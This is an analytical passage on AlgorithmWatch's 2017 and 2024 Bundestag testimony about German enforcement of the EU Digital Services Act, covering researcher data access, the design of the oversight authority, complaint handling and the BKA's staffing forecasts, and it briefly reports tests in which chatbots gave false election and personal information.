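Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reported that Facebook said it had privacy concerns and denied having threatened to sue. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but the people whose pictures appeared in their feeds had not. Facebook's objection on this point deserves more attention than AlgorithmWatch gave it. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted those people's data on arrival, but the add-on had still transmitted the data, and under EU data protection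 law even brief collection needs a legal basis. Public-interest research may well provide one, but no court decided the question.

Facebook had also cited privacy in opposing a New York University project that collected political advertisements through a similar add-on. It suggested that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection authority, required it to act. Writing on behalf of the FTC, Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that this was inaccurate. The letter is a reason to treat Facebook's appeals to privacy with some suspicion, though it does not settle the German case, which fell under different law.

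AlgorithmWatch was more worried that Facebook could change its terms of use at 30 days' notice to prohibit almost any outside study. Spielkamp said the organisation had used the episode to campaign for a right to data in the DSA.

### Chatbots and other requests in 2024

When Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke asked what research could achieve, Spielkamp described two tests of chatbots. Before the 2023 state elections in Hesse and Bavaria, AlgorithmWatch had asked Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, about candidates and polls. He told the committee that 30 percent of the answers were wrong or at least misleading.

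Two days before the hearing, he had also tried Google's Gemini at a panel discussion with the Green politician Anna Christmann. He asked it about corruption allegations against her, and its answer included fictitious accounts of police searches, her resignation and her detention. His question presupposed that allegations existed, and a single attempt cannot show how often such answers occur. The Bing study is better evidence because it produced an error rate, though only for the questions AlgorithmWatch chose.

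Election facts are easy to check, so researchers can find such errors without inside access, but they need Microsoft's records to find out how many voters received false answers and whether a correction worked. AlgorithmWatch had applied for data on Copilot on the day the DSA took full effect, and Spielkamp praised the Network Agency for responding quickly.

Spielkamp also asked for standardised data, which would make studies more efficient, and for permission to change the questions in a pending request. Chatbots change so fast, he said, that having to apply again each time would increase the companies' head start. In her written statement, Sombetzki added that applicants should be able to track the progress of their requests. Spielkamp also argued that the research budget in the German bill was too small. He put the cost of the Instagram study at about 80,000 euros and the budget of a larger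 project on YouTube and TikTok, with several partners, at about 1.2 million euros.

### The right to data in Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. For data that is not public, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also request only the data they need, publish their results free of charge and be able to protect the data. A non-profit such as AlgorithmWatch can qualify if scientific research in the public interest is part of its work.

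The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of minors, or the measures companies take against them. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For Meta, TikTok, X, Google and Microsoft, this is Ireland. German researchers can apply through the Network Agency, which gives an initial assessment. In February 2024, the agency was sympathetic to AlgorithmWatch's efforts to get the Copilot data but could not secure it for them. A company can ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

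Access to public data, such as posts and their view counts, is simpler because researchers apply directly to the platform and do not have to belong to a research organisation. The platform must provide this data in real time where technically possible. Spielkamp mentioned this requirement as one of the improvements in the DSA.

### Slow rules and a first fine

The procedure for accessing non-public data needed detailed EU rules, which the Commission adopted in July 2025. They took effect on 29 October 2025, more than a year after the European elections for which Spielkamp had wanted to repeat the Bing study. Under these rules, the responsible coordinator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold. Researchers can request records of what individual users saw, data behind recommendations and the results of companies' own experiments.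 With such data, researchers could have checked whether Instagram's software reacted to bare skin or to likes.

Researchers who studied the German election campaign of early 2025 still had to examine the platforms from outside. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, found that TikTok and Instagram prioritised extreme right-wing content regardless of a user's interests, but could not determine why. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Democracy in the feed* reports that the hashtag #afd accounted for 40 to 50 percent of party-political posts in young users' feeds, while no other party exceeded 25 percent. It concludes that likes, comments and style could not fully explain the differences. These studies make the 2021 result look less like an accident, but they do not establish its cause.

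Data donation also continued, with nearly 700 German TikTok users giving their data to a project involving the broadcaster BR and Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung. Less than four percent of the videos in an average feed were explicitly political, so a party can dominate the political posts in a feed and still make up very little of what a user watches.

Meanwhile, the Commission began to enforce access to public data. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made applying for data so burdensome that researchers often got incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, one of which concerned terms of use that prohibited even eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. Facebook had used a similar clause against AlgorithmWatch.

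Data from the companies will still need outside checks. In December 2019, shortly before the British general election, almost half of the British advertisements disappeared from Facebook's public archive, and in 2021 academics learned that data Facebook had given them was faulty. Article 40 covers only very large platforms and search engines, so researchers cannot use it to examine a bank's loan software or a police force's crime forecasts, the kind of system Spielkamp mainly discussed in 2017.

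## Oversight bodies and the fate of the 2024 recommendations

Software used by banks and police forces would need some other form of oversight. AlgorithmWatch suggested several bodies in 2017, none in much detail. By 2024 the DSA already required Germany to have an authority for online platforms, so the question had narrowed to how independent that authority would be and how much money and outside advice it would get.

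### From food inspectors to a digital agency

In 2017 the committee asked how to ensure democratic control over the ethical norms behind an AI system. AlgorithmWatch answered that panels of experts should exercise this control, either in public institutions or in "co-regulation" bodies where experts agree on requirements and good practice. It argued that expecting people to judge algorithms themselves would be as unfair as expecting shoppers to test their groceries with a chemistry set in the supermarket. Parliament could leave such decisions to experts, it said, as long as those experts remained answerable to elected representatives.

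The comparison works for faults that experts can measure. A laboratory can count the salmonella in a chicken, and an inspector can close the kitchen. But no measurement could have settled the dispute over COMPAS. AlgorithmWatch partly addressed this difficulty by insisting on democratic control, though it did not say who would appoint the experts or whether they could stop a system. Co-regulation is also difficult because the people who know a system best often work for the company that makes it.

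According to the Bundestag transcript, Spielkamp spoke at the hearing instead of "observation institutions" (*Beobachtungsinstitutionen*), which he brought up while explaining why access to an algorithm's code is of little use. He said that they did not exist yet and that their design would need careful thought. He mentioned no power to order changes. The institution that AlgorithmWatch proposed when asked about a European AI agency was meant for research, so it would have had even less to do with enforcement. These ideas suited AlgorithmWatch's advice that legislators wait, but an observer who finds a harmful system still needs someone with the power to stop it.

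In 2024 AlgorithmWatch wanted an authority with such powers. Sombetzki recommended a separate, fully independent "Digital Services Agency" in the medium term, which would build up expertise. For the time being she accepted the Network Agency, which was about to take on many new tasks and first had to get its new unit working. The bill provided for an evaluation after five years, which would be an obvious occasion to reconsider.

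Svea Windwehr of the Society for Civil Rights also wanted a fully independent authority with its own budget in the long run. Klaus Müller replied that his agency already worked without government instructions when it allocated mobile frequencies and, since the previous autumn, in energy regulation. Ralf Müller-Terpitz objected that the bill created something like an authority within an authority, and wondered why it did not simply give the job to the agency's president, with the necessary independence.

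Tobias Schmid, who spoke for the media authorities of the German states, doubted that centralisation mattered so much. Since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, his colleagues had reported 954 cases of online hate and incitement to the European Commission, while the other 26 member states together had reported 81. These numbers show that a decentralised system can produce many reports, but not how many of them had any effect. Dirk Freytag of the digital economy association drew the opposite lesson from data protection, where he thought the mix of federal and state authorities had prevented effective supervision. He asked for supervision to be as lean and practical as possible, and to advise companies as well as control them.

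Sombetzki's timetable was sensible. Germany had already missed the EU's deadline, and founding a new agency would have delayed enforcement further.

### Deadlines for complaints

Users who think a platform has broken the DSA can complain to the coordinator in their own country. Under the bill, the Network Agency was to remain their contact even if another authority dealt with the case. Lina Ehrig of the consumer organisations wanted the law itself to require a user-friendly system, with the details in the explanatory notes.

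Spielkamp agreed with her and asked for indicators that would make the agency's performance measurable. Otherwise, he said, the planned evaluation could only conclude that things had gone "somehow well or badly", according to the Bundestag transcript. Sombetzki asked for deadlines for the agency to process and answer complaints. She also wanted it to be clear how people could reach the agency while it was examining a case.

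A German deadline would cover only part of the procedure. If a user in Leipzig complains about Instagram, the Network Agency has to pass the complaint to the Irish coordinator, because Meta has its European base in Dublin. The law could give the agency two weeks to forward it, but could not set a deadline for the Irish authority's decision. If that decision then took a year, the German statistics would not show the delay. Deadlines would therefore have to come with figures on how long users wait for a final answer.

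Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom thought the bill described the complaints system well enough. She said the agency should first gain experience and the system would have to develop along with the technology. This is a good argument against prescribing the design of a web form in law, but it is weaker against deadlines because they leave the agency free to choose its methods.

### An advisory board that gets an answer

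The bill gave the advisory board 16 seats, eight of them for civil society. Business associations could be members but individual companies could not. Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research called the board "a somewhat toothless tiger", and Spielkamp took up the phrase a few minutes later. He wanted clear rules on how the coordinator should deal with the board's statements.

Sombetzki gave the example of an expert report, commissioned by the board, that recommends the coordinator change its procedures. Under the bill, the board could then only summon the coordinator's head to a meeting. She asked the legislature to specify how the Network Agency had to respond to recommendations.

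The DSA requires coordinators to act free of outside influence, so the board's recommendations could hardly have been made binding. Ehrig acknowledged this and asked that the coordinator be required to consider them seriously and give reasons for rejecting them. Windwehr wanted much the same, and also wanted the board's meetings broadcast online and its papers published. Mast preferred to give the board special rights to obtain information and to criticise the coordinator in public, which he thought would preserve the coordinator's independence.

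Mast also suggested that the board elect the coordinator's head, or at least propose a candidate, to keep the appointment further from politics. Müller-Terpitz considered this legally defensible but pointed out that it would weaken the head's democratic legitimacy, since politicians would appoint the board, which would then choose the head. AlgorithmWatch made a more modest request for a duty to give reasons, which would have placed little burden on the agency and let outsiders see which advice it ignored.

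### Which crimes platforms must report

Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. In Germany the reports go to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). AlgorithmWatch feared that services would send the BKA masses of user data because "safety" can cover so much, and asked the Bundestag to define the list of crimes more narrowly.

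Article 18 applies to every company that stores content for others, while the older Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) imposed a similar duty only on social networks. Windwehr warned that the police would build huge databases of potentially innocent users. Asked about the risks, Spielkamp said the law should also make clear which data a service has to send. He rejected the idea that companies should pass on as much as possible to make the BKA's work easier.

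The concern was reasonable, but the Bundestag was poorly placed to address it. Müller-Terpitz saw little room for national rules because the DSA harmonises the law completely, applies directly and contains hardly any clauses that let member states deviate. He therefore advised against extending Article 18, and the same reasoning makes it difficult to narrow the article. If the EU requires a service to report a threat, a German list cannot exempt it. Windwehr was more careful than AlgorithmWatch here and asked the Bundestag to examine its options. One option might have been official guidance on which German offences usually meet the European definition.

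### The staffing figures

AlgorithmWatch suspected that the vague definition also explained the BKA's forecast of its future workload. Sombetzki took these figures from the government's bill:

| | At the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | about 6,000 | about 720,000 |
| BKA posts | 44 | 450 |
| Cases per post | 136 | 1,600 |

The last row follows from the other two. The number of cases was to rise 120-fold and the number of posts about tenfold, so each employee would have to handle almost twelve times as many cases. With 200 working days a year, that means eight cases a day instead of fewer than one.

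Sombetzki criticised the bill for not explaining how the forecast related to the number of hosting services in Germany or to the cases recorded so far. She questioned the high number of posts because the forecast was so uncertain. Spielkamp told the committee that the BKA's numbers were "massively exaggerated".

The 450 posts could be justified even if the forecast was far too high. At the old pace of 136 cases per post, 450 people could handle about 61,000 cases a year, less than a tenth of the 720,000 the BKA expected. Handling all of them at that pace would have required 5,280 posts. The BKA must therefore have assumed that most reports would take very little time, or it was asking for far too few people. Sombetzki had good reason to demand an explanation, but her figures do not show that the BKA wanted too many staff.

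Spielkamp made the contrast look even greater at the hearing. He said that the cases passed on so far to Europol and the BKA numbered in the low hundreds, whereas his organisation's written statement had given 6,000 a year. He may have meant only a particular kind of report, but he did not say so. Past numbers were a poor guide in any case, because in March 2022 the administrative court in Cologne had provisionally exempted Google and Meta, two of the largest potential sources of reports, from the reporting duty in the NetzDG.

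The coordinator was to get 70.6 additional posts and the BKA 406, which shows that the government expected most of the work to fall to the BKA. Windwehr also saw an imbalance between criminal prosecution and enforcement of users' rights. The two authorities do different things, though. Reading thousands of individual threats takes many people, while a regulator can change how a platform treats millions of users by winning one case. Müller, too, said his agency needed more staff and money to do what the experts expected of it, including advising companies.

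The coordinator's planned research budget of 300,000 euros a year was about one percent of the 31.4 million euros in added staff costs at the BKA. It would have paid for a quarter of the YouTube and TikTok project that Spielkamp gave as an example. Sombetzki's figure of at least three million euros would have covered two and a half such projects. She justified it by the importance of independent research for enforcement, but did not work out which studies the coordinator needed. Money could also have come from outside the coordinator's budget, since the Federal Ministry of Education and Research had funded the YouTube and TikTok project.

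### Questions from one member

Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke, the group that had invited Spielkamp, was the only member who questioned him. She asked about research, the BKA, and how the Network Agency could help small, non-commercial and decentralised services. Her example was Mastodon, a social network made up of many servers run independently by people and organisations.

Spielkamp said that AlgorithmWatch wanted alternatives to the large commercial platforms, but that legal requirements can easily overwhelm someone who runs a server as a hobby. He hoped the agency would advise such people and write guidelines they could follow with reasonable legal certainty. The DSA already exempts small companies from many platform duties, but even a small server needs a procedure for reports of illegal content.

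He noted that Freytag had described a similar problem for businesses. Freytag said the question-and-answer site gutefrage.net had stopped all of its own software development for six months to prepare for the DSA. Müller cautiously doubted that the rules were so burdensome. Guidelines would have helped both groups, and were one of the few things that both Spielkamp and an industry representative wanted from the agency.

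Members of the governing parties, who could change the bill, asked other experts about some of Spielkamp's other subjects, and so heard much of AlgorithmWatch's programme from them. Armand Zorn of the SPD asked Ehrig how to make complaints easier, and both her and Windwehr how to strengthen the advisory board. Tabea Rößner discussed the coordinator's independence with Mast and Müller-Terpitz.

### What became of the requests

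The experts commented on the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (2024), a bill dated 15 January. The coalition's amendments, in the Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen der SPD, BÜNDNIS 90/Die Grünen und FDP* (2024), followed on 18 March, 26 days after the hearing. Haase and Hakverdi's *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (2024) reported on the bill for the budget committee on 20 March, and the plenary passed the law the next day.

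The law of 6 May 2024 left the coordinator in the Network Agency instead of creating a separate agency. The bill had proposed this arrangement, and AlgorithmWatch had accepted it for the time being. The law could not change the wording of Article 18, so the European definition of reportable crimes remained broad. It is unclear how far the coalition's amendments met the requests on complaint deadlines, the board's recommendations and the research budget.

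Spielkamp's call to keep the legal contact person in Germany faced legal obstacles similar to those facing the request on crimes. The bill kept the requirement only for social networks based outside the EU, which was little help against the largest platforms because most have their European base in Ireland. Dehmel and Mast saw no legal room for the rule, while Müller-Terpitz thought it defensible for court documents but risky. Together with the law, the Bundestag (2024) passed a resolution that opens with experience under the NetzDG, the law that had introduced the contact person. The resolution appears to take up Spielkamp's point, but it cannot oblige platforms to accept documents from German courts.

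Even a change that matched AlgorithmWatch's wording exactly would be weak evidence of Spielkamp's influence, because Windwehr made all of AlgorithmWatch's main requests in her opening statement: a separate authority, an easier complaints procedure, a duty to respond to the board, a narrower list of crimes and more research money. She had also been nominated by the SPD, one of the governing parties. Showing that Spielkamp made the difference would require a member who credited him or a phrase that only AlgorithmWatch had used.

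Industry also had reservations. On the day of the vote, Bitkom (2024) welcomed the end of a long delay but said the new rules would succeed only if they also worked for the companies concerned.

### Spielkamp on the board

The Bundestag later elected Spielkamp to the advisory board he had called toothless. His election shows that members of the Bundestag thought him qualified to advise the coordinator, but it does not show that they agreed with his proposals. As one of the board's 16 members, he can now raise the subjects of his testimony with the authority itself.

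Spielkamp's seat also creates a possible conflict of interest, since the Network Agency may have to assess AlgorithmWatch's applications for platform data. His experience as an applicant is useful to a board that advises on research, but he should stay out of discussions of his own organisation's requests.

In October 2024 the coordinator approved its first "trusted flagger", the reporting office REspect! in Baden-Württemberg. Platforms must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers but still decide for themselves whether to remove a post. In January 2025, shortly before the federal election, the coordinator rehearsed with large platforms how they would react to attempts at manipulation. The digital committee put DSA enforcement and election protection on its agenda for 29 January (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung*, 2025).

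The coordinator must also report on its work every year to the federal legislature and the European Commission. The Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025) reached the Bundestag as a printed paper dated 11 August 2025. The Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) came out on 29 April 2026. The reports also cover what other authorities do under the DSA. Annual reporting partly provides the measurable supervision Spielkamp wanted, since members can compare one year with the next without waiting five years for the evaluation. Windwehr went further and asked for a separate report by the BKA on how many notifications it receives and what it does with them. Those figures would also show whether the forecast of 720,000 cases was as exaggerated as Spielkamp said.

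The law may soon cover more than platforms' duties under the DSA. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung einer Verordnung der Europäischen Union zum Datenaustausch* (2025) proposed adding rules on data about short-term rentals and on discrimination banned by EU law. If the Network Agency keeps acquiring tasks in this way, it will gain experience with digital regulation, but its platform unit will also have to compete with a growing amount of other work for staff and attention, which is one of the risks a separate agency was meant to avoid.
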